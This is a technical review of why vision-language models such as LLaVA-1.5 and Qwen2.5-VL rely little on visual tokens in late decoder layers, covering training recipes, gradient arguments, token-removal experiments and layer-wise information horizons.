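# Training recipe and the use of late-layer visual tokens in vision-language models

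## How these models are built and trained, and the finding to be explained

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can supply a photograph and a question and get a written answer. In most open models, a network trained on images turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, and a pretrained language model processes them together with the words of the question. The visual tokens usually far outnumber the words, and processing them in every layer of the language model takes considerable computation.

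Much of that computation appears to be unnecessary. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, one can delete every visual token about halfway through the language model with little or no drop in scores on many benchmarks. Researchers disagree about why. The later layers may not need visual tokens in any model of this design, or the cause may be the training recipe, which covers the data, the order of the training stages, the choice of which parts to train, and the loss. Developers can change the recipe without changing the network's design.

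Newer models outperform LLaVA-1.5 by a wide margin, but its data and training procedure are public, so other groups can rerun or alter the training. For that reason, the fine-tuning experiments in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) still use the 7-billion-parameter version.

### The three parts of LLaVA-1.5

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA-1.5 from a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder. The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and produces one feature vector per patch, or 576 in total. The projector, a small two-layer network, maps each vector to a visual token in the space of the decoder's word embeddings (the vectors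 that represent words at its input). The language decoder is Vicuna v1.5, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA 2, and has 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The parts differ greatly in size. The release post for LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA, lists 304 million parameters for the encoder of the 7B version, 21 million for the projector and 6.7 billion for the decoder (LLaVA, 2024).

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) explain in *What's in the Image?* that the visual tokens come before the question, the question comes before the answer, and attention lets a token draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. A visual token's state therefore cannot depend on the question, but the question's tokens can take in image information at every layer. The first word of the answer depends on the state of the last input token, which image information can reach in two ways. In the direct pathway, the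 last input token attends to the visual tokens itself. In the text-mediated pathway, the information first moves into the question's tokens and reaches the last input token from there.

### Two training stages

The training procedure has an alignment stage and an instruction stage. It comes from the first LLaVA model, which Liu, Li and colleagues had introduced some months earlier in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

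The alignment stage trains only the projector and keeps the weights of the encoder and decoder frozen. The data are image-caption pairs, each turned into a request to describe the image briefly, with the caption as the correct answer. LLaVA-1.5 uses 558,000 pairs. The LLaVA-1.5 paper calls this the same pretraining dataset as before, although the earlier paper counts 595,000 pairs, filtered from the web-caption collection CC3M. One pass through the 558,000 pairs in batches of 256 required roughly 2,200 weight updates and took about six hours on eight A100 GPUs.

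The instruction stage trains the projector and decoder together on 665,000 examples of questions, requests and answers. One pass in batches of 128 takes about 5,200 updates, or about twenty hours on the same machine. The CLIP encoder stays frozen in both stages, so if its features leave out some detail of an image, neither stage can restore it.

Both stages use the ordinary language-modelling loss, restricted to the answer:

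$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{answer}} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v,\, x_{<i}\right)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $x_i$ is the answer token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $\theta$ is the set of weights being trained. The sum has no terms for the visual tokens or the question. Training still shapes how the decoder processes visual tokens, because the error on an answer token propagates back through attention to the states that contributed to it. But no term specifies what a visual token should contain at any layer, and after layer 32 the states at the 576 visual positions are not used.

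### What the instruction data contain

About half of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data is short-answer data, although people often describe the whole mixture that way. The LLaVA-1.5 paper (Liu et al.) lists every dataset in the mixture with its prompt. Four question-answering sets (VQAv2, GQA, OKVQA and OCRVQA) use the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" and supply 244,000 examples, or 37% of the total. Another 66,000 examples, from A-OKVQA, require the letter of a multiple-choice option, which brings the share to 47%.

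The largest block of the remainder is 158,000 examples carried over from the first LLaVA, which Liu and colleagues divide into 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers with step-by-step reasoning. In a further 134,000 examples, from RefCOCO and Visual Genome, the model has to describe a marked region of the image briefly or give the coordinates of a box around the region that a sentence refers to. TextCaps adds 22,000 one-sentence captions of images that contain text, and ShareGPT adds 40,000 conversations with no image. Examples about text in images, from OCRVQA and TextCaps, make up about 15% of the mixture.

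*Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) sorts the same visual data by answer format and classes everything except the 158,000 open-ended examples as brief or restricted. This looser description is more accurate than "short-answer," which tends to suggest tasks that a model can solve with a coarse impression of the image. A box coordinate or a one-line caption is brief, but producing one is not obviously such a task.

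Counting examples may also mislead. The developers merged all questions about one image into a single conversation, so one "example" can hold several one-word answers. But the loss applies to tokens, and a paragraph of description contains many more of them than a one-word answer, so short answers probably make up less than 47% of what the loss covers. Long answers don't guarantee close attention to the picture either. A text-only GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 open-ended examples from human captions and lists of object boxes, without access to the images, so visual detail missing from those sources could not reliably appear in the answers.

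### How other recipes differ

Later developers changed nearly every element of this recipe. The LLaVA team kept the two stages for LLaVA-NeXT but trained the full model, including the encoder, in the second, and added documents and charts to the data. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) dropped the separate projector stage and trained all parameters from the start on long descriptions, averaging 196 words, that people had spoken aloud. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder trained from scratch. In *InternVL3*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed text and multimodal data in a single pretraining stage. In the table, OCR (optical character recognition) data involve reading text in images, and grounding data tie words to places in an image.

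| Model | Vision encoder | OCR and document data | Grounding data | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Frozen in both stages | OCRVQA and TextCaps, 102,000 examples | RefCOCO and Visual Genome, 134,000 examples | 558,000 pairs, then 665,000 instruction examples |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Frozen in the alignment stage, trained in the instruction stage | DocVQA and SynDog-EN in place of TextCaps; also ChartQA, DVQA, AI2D | No change reported | 558,000 pairs, then 760,000 instruction examples |
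| Molmo | Trained from the start | 2.3 million questions on synthetic charts, tables and documents, plus public sets | 2.3 million pointing examples | 712,000 captioned images, then a fine-tuning mixture |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Trained from scratch in pretraining, frozen in post-training | Multilingual OCR, full document parsing, 1 million charts, 6 million tables | Boxes and points, over 10,000 object categories | About 4.1 trillion tokens, then about 2 million instruction examples |
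| InternVL3 | Trained jointly with the decoder in pretraining | OCR, charts, documents | Listed as "knowledge grounding"; also screen-interface data | About 200 billion tokens, then 21.7 million instruction examples |

Molmo and LLaVA-1.5 start from the same CLIP encoder, so their encoders differ only in whether they are trained further. During Molmo's caption pretraining, Deitke and colleagues applied dropout, the random zeroing of activations, only to the text tokens, which they said was meant to make the model rely more on the image. Of all the choices in these five recipes, this one most directly targets how much the decoder uses its visual tokens.

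Where the reports describe the pretraining loss, the models hardly differ in which tokens it covers. Zhu and colleagues compute InternVL3's loss on text tokens only and use visual tokens purely as context, as in LLaVA-1.5. If the two models have different depth profiles (curves that show how much a model depends on its visual tokens at each decoder layer), a loss on visual tokens cannot explain the difference, because neither model's pretraining includes one.

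The recipes otherwise differ in so many ways that comparing two released models rarely isolates the effect of any one difference. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT are the closest pair, since their 7B versions can share the CLIP encoder, the pretrained projector and the Vicuna decoder. But they still differ in their data mixture and in whether the encoder is trained, and LLaVA-NeXT accepts images with up to four times as many pixels.

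### The finding

The first evidence came from efforts to reduce the computation these models need. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, recorded attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B while it generated answers for 1,000 image-text pairs. In the first two of its 32 layers, visual tokens received on average half as much attention as tokens of the system prompt, the fixed text that opens every input. In the other 30 layers, they received only 0.21% as much. The researchers then built FastV, a method that ranks visual tokens after layer 2 by the attention they receive and discards the lowest. Discarding half of the visual tokens lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 69.8 to 69.7.

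Larger cuts lowered the average score to 67.1 with three quarters of the visual tokens removed and to 55.2 with nine tenths removed. Most of the loss was on the two captioning benchmarks. On MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, the score was 34.8 with all visual tokens and 35.0 with a tenth of them, which suggests that this benchmark is poor at detecting whether a model uses the image. Chen and colleagues also found that discarding a random half of the tokens worked almost as well as discarding the least-attended half. FastV therefore shows mainly that visual tokens duplicate one another. It does not show whether the later layers need any visual tokens, because half of them remain up to layer 32.

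In *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) removed all visual tokens from layer 16 of 32 onward in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its score went from 64.09 to 64.00 on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 85.83 to 85.96 on POPE, a set of questions about whether given objects are present. A control experiment on MME, a collection of yes-or-no questions, supports their interpretation that image information had by then moved into the text tokens. The model scored 1,866 normally, 971 with no image, 1,872 with the real image in the first 16 layers only, and 845 with a blank white image in those layers.

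Lin and colleagues' results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B do not fit easily with a simple version of the recipe explanation. That model had a trained encoder and more document data, yet it too tolerated the removal of its visual tokens at layer 16 of 32, with MMBench unchanged at 67.18. However, the six benchmarks in the comparison consist almost entirely of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. There were also small losses on MME subtests, where LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 143 to 133 on object position and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 140 to 137.5 on OCR.

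*VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest result for the late layers, roughly the last third of the decoder. Fan and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, a benchmark of short-answer questions about objects and their relations in photographs. Removing all visual tokens from layer 26 of 32 onward changed the score from 61.95 to 61.91, while removing them from layer 20 onward lowered it to 59.13. Halfway is therefore too early for GQA. Its information horizon, the layer beyond which removing visual tokens does not lower the score on a given task, lies somewhere between layers 20 and 26. When the method chose the exit layer separately for each input, the average exit layer was 23.9.

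The model's instruction data include 72,000 GQA examples, and adding them during development raised its GQA score from 51.4 to 62.0. Because GQA uses the kind of question the model trained on, with the same one-word answer format, it is about the least likely test to reveal a need for visual information in late layers.

Removing visual tokens does more harm when answers are longer, though apparently not when they are removed only from the late layers. Fan and colleagues also removed visual tokens only after the model's first pass over the input, from the stored states it uses to generate the rest of its answer. Removing them at all 32 layers lowered the GQA score only from 62.0 to 61.7, but lowered the score on MM-Vet, which calls for fuller replies, from 31.2 to 26.1. Removing them only at layers 26 to 32 left the MM-Vet score at 31.1.

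Kaduri and colleagues found something similar when InternVL2-76B, a much larger model with a different training recipe, wrote free-form descriptions of 80 photographs. Blocking attention to the visual tokens after layer 40 of 80 hardly changed which objects the descriptions mentioned, so short answers at test time cannot be the whole explanation. However, the scoring counted objects and ignored attributes such as colour, so it could have missed a loss of finer detail. Describing a photograph is also far less demanding than transcribing a page, as systems such as DeepSeek-OCR do.

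### Four ways of measuring reliance

Researchers measure a model's reliance on its visual tokens in four ways:

- A removal test deletes some or all visual tokens from a chosen layer onward and measures the change in performance.
- An attention measurement records how much weight other tokens give to the visual tokens at each layer.
- Probing tries to decode image content from the internal states at a given layer, with a small trained classifier or with the model's own output vocabulary.
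- Swapping, or causal patching, replaces internal states with those from a run on a different image and checks whether the answer follows the replacement.

Heavy attention to a visual token does not always indicate that the model uses it. In the VisiPruner experiments, Fan and colleagues masked the 10% of visual tokens that received the most attention in the first two of 32 layers, and the GQA score stayed at 62.0. They also projected the last input token's state onto the vocabulary for a photograph of a shop sign reading "Luxmi Jewellers", and the fragment "Lux" appeared by layer 25. This shows that the information was present at that layer, but not which earlier states supplied it.

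Removal also has a weakness, because it puts the decoder in a condition that did not occur in training. Blocking the text's attention to all 576 visual tokens in the first two layers cut the GQA score from 61.95 to 57.41, but the score returned to 61.98 when Fan and colleagues redirected the same attention onto a single, randomly chosen visual token. The drop therefore came almost entirely from the disturbance to the attention weights rather than from missing image content, so it is little evidence that those layers extract something from the image. Swapping is less exposed to this problem because it changes the content of the tokens but not their number.

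## Why training could make late visual tokens redundant, and the rival explanations

According to the recipe hypothesis, LLaVA-1.5's late layers could use visual tokens, but doing so rarely lowered the training loss. The argument starts from that loss and from how an error in the answer changes the way the decoder processes the image.

### How the loss reaches a visual token

Training computes the loss only on the answer tokens. *Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) states that when a sequence starts with $N$ visual tokens, only the outputs after position $N$ have a target.

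Let $h_j^{(\ell)}$ be the state of token $j$ after layer $\ell$ of 32, and let $g_j^{(\ell)}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that state, which measures how a small change in the state would change the loss. After layer 32, the model converts each state into a prediction of the next token. The predictions at visual positions have no target, so $g_v^{(32)} = 0$ for every visual token $v$. For earlier layers, the chain rule gives

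$$g_v^{(\ell)} = \sum_{u \,\geq\, v} \left(\frac{\partial h_u^{(\ell+1)}}{\partial h_v^{(\ell)}}\right)^{\!\top} g_u^{(\ell+1)} + \sum_{t} \left(\frac{\partial h_t^{(\ell+1)}}{\partial h_v^{(\ell)}}\right)^{\!\top} g_t^{(\ell+1)}$$

The first sum covers the visual token itself and the visual tokens after it. The second covers the text positions $t$ that follow the image. At the top of the decoder the first sum is zero, so a visual state after layer 31 receives gradient only from text positions that attend to it in layer 32. A visual state after layer 30 receives gradient from attention in layer 31 and, indirectly, from attention in layer 32. At any depth, every path from the loss to a visual token passes through a text position that attends to a visual token at some layer. In the rest of this section, a "read" means a text position attending to a visual token.

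The size of the gradient depends on the attention weight. For one attention head, ignoring normalisation,

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial h_v} = a_{tv}\left[\,W_V + (W_V h_v - o_t)\,\frac{q_t^{\top} W_K}{\sqrt{d}}\,\right]$$

where $a_{tv}$ is the weight that text position $t$ gives to visual token $v$, $o_t$ is the head's output, $q_t$ is its query, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce keys and values, and $d$ is the width of the head. The factor $a_{tv}$ multiplies everything in the brackets, so a visual token that receives almost no attention also receives almost no gradient through that head. Low attention can therefore sustain itself.

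Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, measured the share of text tokens' attention that goes to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 500 examples from the model's instruction data. The share was 0.68 in the first layer, 0.07 four layers later and about 0.04 after layer 18 of 32. Across 576 visual tokens, 0.04 is an average of about 0.00007 per token. But these measurements come from a fully trained model, and the tendency toward low weights may predate the decoder's training on images.

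A layer can read visual tokens without updating them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShortV*, scored each layer of LLaVA-1.5 by freezing the visual tokens in that layer (leaving their states unchanged) and measuring how far the model's output distribution moved. The last layer always scores zero under any training recipe, because no later layer uses its updated visual states. Text positions in that layer, layer 32, can still read the visual states that layer 31 produced. When Yuan and colleagues froze the visual tokens in the 19 lowest-scoring of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, its GQA score fell from 61.9 to 60.9. Removing the tokens from layer 16 onward lowered it to 55.1. Although the two interventions affect different sets of layers, the gap suggests that some layers need to read visual tokens but not update them.

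The gradient argument is limited in what it can explain because it also applies to most question tokens. They have no target during instruction tuning either, and except for the last input token, their final-layer outputs receive no gradient. Question tokens differ from visual tokens in that the decoder's text pretraining scored its predictions at text positions, while no stage of LLaVA-1.5's training scored predictions at visual positions.

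Even without a gradient, late visual states can carry content that no text position reads. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that visual tokens match the decoder's word embeddings poorly at the input but often decode to words relevant to their image patch at the output. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) also found meaningful structure in visual tokens at deep layers, although these tokens never attend to the question. This is probably because visual and text tokens pass through the same weights, which training on text has shaped.

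### The three parts of the hypothesis

The first possible cause is that training answers are short. If a question asks for the colour of a bus and the answer is "red", reading the visual tokens once in the middle of the decoder is enough to bring the colour to the last input token. If that token's state already determines "red" after layer 15, reading the visual tokens again at layer 25 can hardly lower the loss, so training does little to build or maintain the later read. If most examples are like this, the later layers can specialise in turning an already determined answer into the right output token.

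In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) found a sequence of processing stages in LLaVA-1.5-7B that fits this account. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify a dog's breed from the state of the last input token, then varied the wording of the question and the format of the answer. The decision appeared to form in layers 12 to 15 of 32, and from layer 16 onward the states depended increasingly on the answer's format. However, their basic question, whether the image showed an animal, is too easy to reveal what the later layers do when a question is hard.

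A frozen encoder could make late visual tokens redundant by limiting the detail they carry. CLIP learned from captions, which seldom depend on a small digit or a thin line. If its visual tokens carry mostly coarse content, a few layers of the language model can extract it, and later layers gain nothing from attending to those tokens. When the encoder is unfrozen, errors on detailed questions can update its weights, so it can learn to keep the missing detail.

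This part of the hypothesis has a weak step, because the decoder would not necessarily use more detailed visual features in later layers. A trained encoder might instead produce features that the decoder can use earlier. Visual tokens may already be fairly well processed when they enter the decoder. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the informative tokens match the decoder's middle-layer states in vector norm and that the decoder's shallowest layers change them little. Yu and Lee say that the difference between frozen and co-trained encoders still needs to be examined, although one of their three models, LLaVA-NeXT, comes from a recipe that trains the encoder.

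In *DV-SFT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe visual tokens as trained only indirectly, as context for the text. On this account, visual token states that receive little attention also receive little training and lose detail, which makes attending to them later even less useful.

*Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports such a pattern in models built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Visual tokens grew more alike with depth, and the relations among them drifted away from those among the input features. The paper attributes this to the text-only objective. The pattern appeared with three encoders (SigLIP 2, CLIP and DINOv2), but all were frozen, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of freezing.

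Other results in the paper make the attribution less certain. Adding only a loss for reconstructing masked visual features made the visual tokens less alike at first, but later more alike than in the baseline. The paper also compares this to a collapse in vision-only models, which no text objective could have caused.

*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2025) makes the related argument that next-token prediction gives only a weak, indirect signal for directing answer tokens' attention to the relevant part of the image. The paper adds a loss on the attention itself. Training with such a loss is the natural way to test this part of the hypothesis. Comparing LLaVA-1.5 with InternVL3 cannot replace that test, because neither model was pretrained with a loss on visual tokens.

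### Whether longer answers require later reading

The short-answer argument does not imply that training on long answers would make the model read the image in later layers. To write a 100-word description, the decoder runs at least 100 times, once for each new token, and each run passes through all 32 layers. The model may have to use the image in every run, but it could read it in layers 10 to 20 each time.

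Kaduri and colleagues provide a good test in InternVL2-76B. They compared the objects named in descriptions from the altered and original models using an F1 score, which penalizes both omitted and invented objects. A language model matched the objects imperfectly, so even an essentially unaffected description scored about 0.8. When generated words could not attend to visual tokens at any layer and had to rely on what the prompt's tokens had absorbed, the score fell to 0.4. The long descriptions therefore depended on reading the visual tokens repeatedly. But when generated words could attend to visual tokens only in layers 20 to 40 of 80, the scores were between 0.75 and 0.81, close to those of the original model.

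A model needs to read visual tokens in later layers when what it must look for depends on the result of an earlier computation. To read a value from a line chart, it may have to find a name in the legend, identify its colour, follow the line of that colour and read off the height. If the answer must be a single number, all of these steps have to fit into one pass through the decoder, and the last read may come in a late layer. If the model can write out intermediate results, each step can start at the first layer of a new pass. The depth of reading required therefore depends on how many dependent visual steps the answer requires per pass, so short answers could require deeper reading than long ones on some questions, which is the opposite of what the simple version of the hypothesis predicts.

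Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) found in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* that removing visual tokens at a given layer harms captions more than single-token answers, which they attribute to repeated use of the image. Part of the difference could arise because small effects accumulate over a longer output. Suppose that removing the tokens changes each word independently with a probability of only 1%. A one-word answer then stays the same 99% of the time, while a 50-word caption stays entirely the same only about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). The caption looks more dependent on late layers even though the effect per word is identical. Comparing the effect per word would avoid this problem, provided the model continues from the same preceding text with and without the visual tokens.

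### Rival explanations

The most serious rival explanation is that the division of labour between layers was already present in the language model before visual training. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested text-only models with 32 layers, including Llama2-7B, the base of LLaVA-1.5's decoder. At a chosen layer, they replaced the states of all tokens before the current one with random vectors. The models could still name a country's capital almost as well as before when the replacement was made in roughly the last 30% of the layers. In another experiment, they asked for the capital of Italy and replaced the state for "Italy" with the state for "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer to "Paris" in the earlier layers, but in the last third the model still answered "Rome".

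Late layers can therefore make little use of earlier tokens even in a model that has never processed an image. LLaVA-1.5's training updates the decoder only during the short instruction stage. If late-layer attention to visual tokens is low from the start, the gradient argument predicts that training will only weakly push those layers to use the tokens. The recipe would then leave an inherited pattern in place. A richer recipe might still change that pattern, so inheritance and the recipe hypothesis are partly compatible.

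In text-only tests, however, there was evidently no fixed depth at which language models stopped needing earlier tokens. On simple arithmetic with Llemma-7B, a model tuned for mathematics, random replacement was harmless only in about the last 10% of the layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. On questions about a paragraph, random replacement was harmless for Llama2-7B after 25 to 27 layers, but never fully harmless for Mistral-7B.

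Yuan and colleagues also present evidence of inheritance. In LLaVA-1.5, as in text-only models, the middle to deep layers contribute least to processing text, so the researchers conclude that visual instruction tuning does not greatly change how the decoder handles text. For visual tokens, they found instead that the initial and deep layers contribute little. But their test on text also freezes the last input token, whose final state produces the answer, so text tokens would score higher in the last layer in any case. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments are the fairer comparison because they disturb only the tokens before the last one.

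A related view is that image information turns into language as it passes through the layers. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) predicts that information found only in the image dominates in early layers, overlap between image and text grows in the middle layers, and information found only in language dominates in late layers if the conversion has succeeded. This prediction does not depend on short answers or a frozen encoder.

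The depth at which visual tokens become redundant may also depend on the task. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) located the information horizon of LLaVA-1.5-7B near layer 15 of 32 on general questions and near layer 24 on questions that require reading text. The weights are the same in both cases, so the training recipe cannot account for the difference. This counts against the hypothesis that training fixes a depth beyond which the decoder never uses the image, but the recipe could still move the horizon for a given task.

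General capability is harder to separate from the recipe because it is partly a product of it. Wu and colleagues placed the horizon of Qwen2.5-VL-7B near layer 20 of 28 on general questions and near layer 27 on text-reading ones, both proportionally deeper than in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They attribute this to stronger visual ability. Ability might matter because removing late visual tokens does not lower a model's score on questions it would have got wrong anyway. On TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 85.4 and LLaVA-1.5-7B 58.3, so the stronger model has more correct answers to lose. Testing capability as a separate cause would require comparing models that perform equally well after different training.

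The size of the language model may matter even when the training recipe stays the same. Liu and Wu found that predictions decoded from the visual positions had moved halfway to their final form at layer 22 of 32 (69% of the way through) in LLaVA-1.5-7B and at layer 33 of 40 (82%) in the 13B version. This suggests that visual states develop later in the larger model, but it does not establish that text positions read them later.

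Models also differ in design. With more visual tokens, each can cover a smaller part of the image, which may add detail that is useful in late layers or only add duplicates. Where image features enter the decoder also matters. Flamingo, an earlier model that Liu and Wu contrast with LLaVA, has cross-attention blocks between its language layers, so image features enter at several depths.

In Liu and Wu's redesign of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visual tokens pass through one newly trained side layer after layer 18, and text positions cannot attend to them again until the final layer. In that layer, attention to the image rose to 1.77 times its level in the original model, while average accuracy stayed close to the original. Because the redesign used LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, this result suggests that a late layer can direct more attention to images without richer data. It is less clear whether the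 answers depend on that attention, since text positions had already attended to the image in the first 18 layers.

Finally, some of the apparent redundancy may come from the choice of measure. Yuan and colleagues warn against perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, because it rises relatively little when the visual tokens are missing, even though accuracy on visual tasks drops sharply. They also found that cosine similarity between a layer's input and output overstates redundancy in shallow layers and understates it in deep ones. A small early change can affect every later layer, while a large late change may have no effect. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) reports that late visual states still changed substantially, but that freezing them reduced performance only slightly on four benchmarks.

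Ghosh and colleagues replaced the visual states in later layers with those from earlier layers and found that captions hardly changed in meaning. This is strong evidence that updating visual tokens in late layers is unnecessary. However, text tokens could still attend to the substituted states, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention to visual tokens in late layers is also unnecessary.

### What each explanation predicts

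Changing one factor at a time could distinguish many of these explanations. The table gives the expected effect of each change on the depth at which visual tokens stop mattering. In the first three columns, the experimenter changes one factor, retrains the model and repeats the same test. In the last, the experimenter keeps the weights fixed and changes only the test. If the cause is the absence of visual supervision, the depth should change little in any column, because testing that explanation requires changing the loss, which none of the columns does. If the cause is general capability, the depth should shift wherever scores improve, so a shift supports another explanation only if scores stay level.

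| Explanation | Richer data | Unfrozen encoder | Different language model | More demanding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer data | Later, if answers need more dependent visual steps | Little change | Little change | Little change; the model makes more errors instead |
| Frozen encoder | Little change while the encoder is frozen | Later on fine detail, if the decoder does not simply use the better features sooner | Little change | Little change where the features lack the detail |
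| No visual supervision | Little change under the same loss | Little change under the same loss | Little change under the same loss | Little change; late states have lost the detail |
| Inherited layer roles | Little change, unless training is long enough to rewrite late layers | Little change | Moves to match the new model's behaviour on text | Moves as it does on comparable text-only tasks |
| Task demands | No change on the same test | No change on the same test | No change on the same test | Later for fine detail or dependent steps |
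| General capability | Later if scores rise | Later if scores rise | Later if scores rise | Later only where the model can solve the task |
| Token count or feature injection | No change if the design stays the same | No change if the design stays the same | No change if the design stays the same | Later where extra tokens or injected features supply needed detail |
| Measurement artefact | Measures disagree | Measures disagree | Measures disagree | Shifts with output length or scoring rule |

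## Removing visual tokens layer by layer in general-purpose models

In removal tests, Wu and colleagues found a deeper information horizon in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in LLaVA-1.5-7B, as the recipe hypothesis predicts. Several rival explanations also predict this, so the finding is useful only if the size or pattern of the difference can distinguish between them.

### The information score

Wu and colleagues began by testing several token pruning methods, which try to keep only the most useful visual tokens. When they removed 90% of the tokens around layers 16 to 20 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of these methods did better than keeping tokens at random. Either the methods chose badly at that depth, or the tokens no longer differed in usefulness.

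To find out, they gave every visual token a score at every layer. The decoder runs normally up to layer $i$. The researchers then delete all visual tokens except token $k$, run the remaining layers, and note the probability of the first token of the correct answer. They repeat this with token $k$ deleted as well. The score is the difference:

$$I_i(V_k) = p\left(y \mid H_k^{(i)}, H_T^{(i)}\right) - p\left(y \mid H_T^{(i)}\right)$$

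Here $y$ is the first token of the correct answer, and $H_k^{(i)}$ and $H_T^{(i)}$ are the states of visual token $k$ and of the text after layer $i$. If the probability of "red" were 0.62 with one visual token from the picture of a bus and 0.55 with no visual tokens, that token would score 0.07.

In both runs, the text states have already passed through $i$ layers with the whole image present, so a score near zero at layer 20 means the visual token adds almost nothing to what the text states already hold. The token may still contain a lot of information about the image.

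Visual tokens duplicate one another, so deleting one and leaving the other 575 in place usually changes almost nothing. Wu and colleagues pruned at layer 3 of 32 using either single-token deletion, the more obvious measure, or their own. Theirs did as well or better, especially when few tokens remained.

In the first seven layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores differed widely between tokens, and high scores clustered on relevant objects, such as the player in a baseball photograph. The differences shrank from layer 9, and by layer 16 every token scored close to zero. This explains the pruning puzzle, since at that depth it no longer matters which tokens are removed.

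To check the score, Wu and colleagues deleted the 75% of tokens that scored lowest at layer 10 of 32. Performance rose by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA, which they attribute to the removal of distracting tokens. But computing the score requires the correct answer, so keeping the highest-scoring tokens partly means keeping those that push the model toward that answer. The gain confirms that the score tracks influence on the output, but it is weak evidence that the deleted tokens harmed performance.

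The score also covers only the first token of the answer. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis using the average probability over the whole correct answer, and the score again fell in the deep layers.

### The horizons in relative depth

Wu and colleagues then removed all visual tokens at each layer in turn and looked for the information horizon on six benchmarks. The model mostly needs a general impression of the image for MME, POPE and ScienceQA (school science questions), but it has to read text for TextVQA, OCRVQA and OCRBench. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 decoder layers and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28, so the approximate horizons are easier to compare as fractions of total depth.

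| | General questions | Text-reading questions | Gap between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15/32 = 0.47 | 24/32 = 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20/28 = 0.71 | 27/28 = 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gap between models | 0.25 | 0.21 | |

The horizons differ by nine and seven layers between tasks and by five and three layers between models. Only the gap between models could come from the recipe. Counted in layers, the task appears to matter about twice as much as the model, but as fractions of depth the gaps are nearly equal. These figures are too imprecise to show which gap is larger, because the horizons are approximate readings from curves and one layer is 0.03 or 0.04 of the total depth.

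Comparing the models by relative depth requires assuming that layer 16 of 32 has roughly the same function as layer 14 of 28, which nobody has established for these two decoders. But the direction of the difference doesn't depend on that assumption. On general questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B has 17 layers left after its horizon and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has eight. On text-reading questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B has eight left and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has one.

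In a third model, InternVL3.5-8B, Wu and colleagues put the horizons near layers 20 and 34 of the decoder's 36, or 0.56 and 0.94 of its depth. The model resembles Qwen2.5-VL-7B on text-reading questions but is closer to LLaVA-1.5-7B on general questions.

The horizon also depends on how much loss counts as "no loss". Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Fungible*, made this explicit. If $A_0$ is the normal score and $A_\ell$ the score when visual tokens disappear after layer $\ell$, the horizon at tolerance $\epsilon$ is

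$$h_\epsilon = \min\left\{\ell : \frac{A_0 - A_\ell}{A_0} \leq \epsilon\right\}$$

They measured the horizon for the same two models on 14 metrics from 12 benchmarks. With a tolerance of 1%, the median horizon was layer 18 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.56 of the model's depth) and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.75). With a tolerance of 5%, the medians fell to 15.5 (0.48) and 19 (0.68). The models differ by about 0.19 in relative depth at both tolerances, so the stricter threshold does not explain the difference.

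Less expectedly, Fu and colleagues found that the two models had similar horizons on text-heavy tasks and differed most on localization, where the model has to give the position of an object that a phrase describes. On the RefCOCO family of benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B needed its visual tokens up to layer 18 or 19 of 32 at the 1% tolerance. On two of the three, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed them up to layer 27 of 28 at every tolerance.

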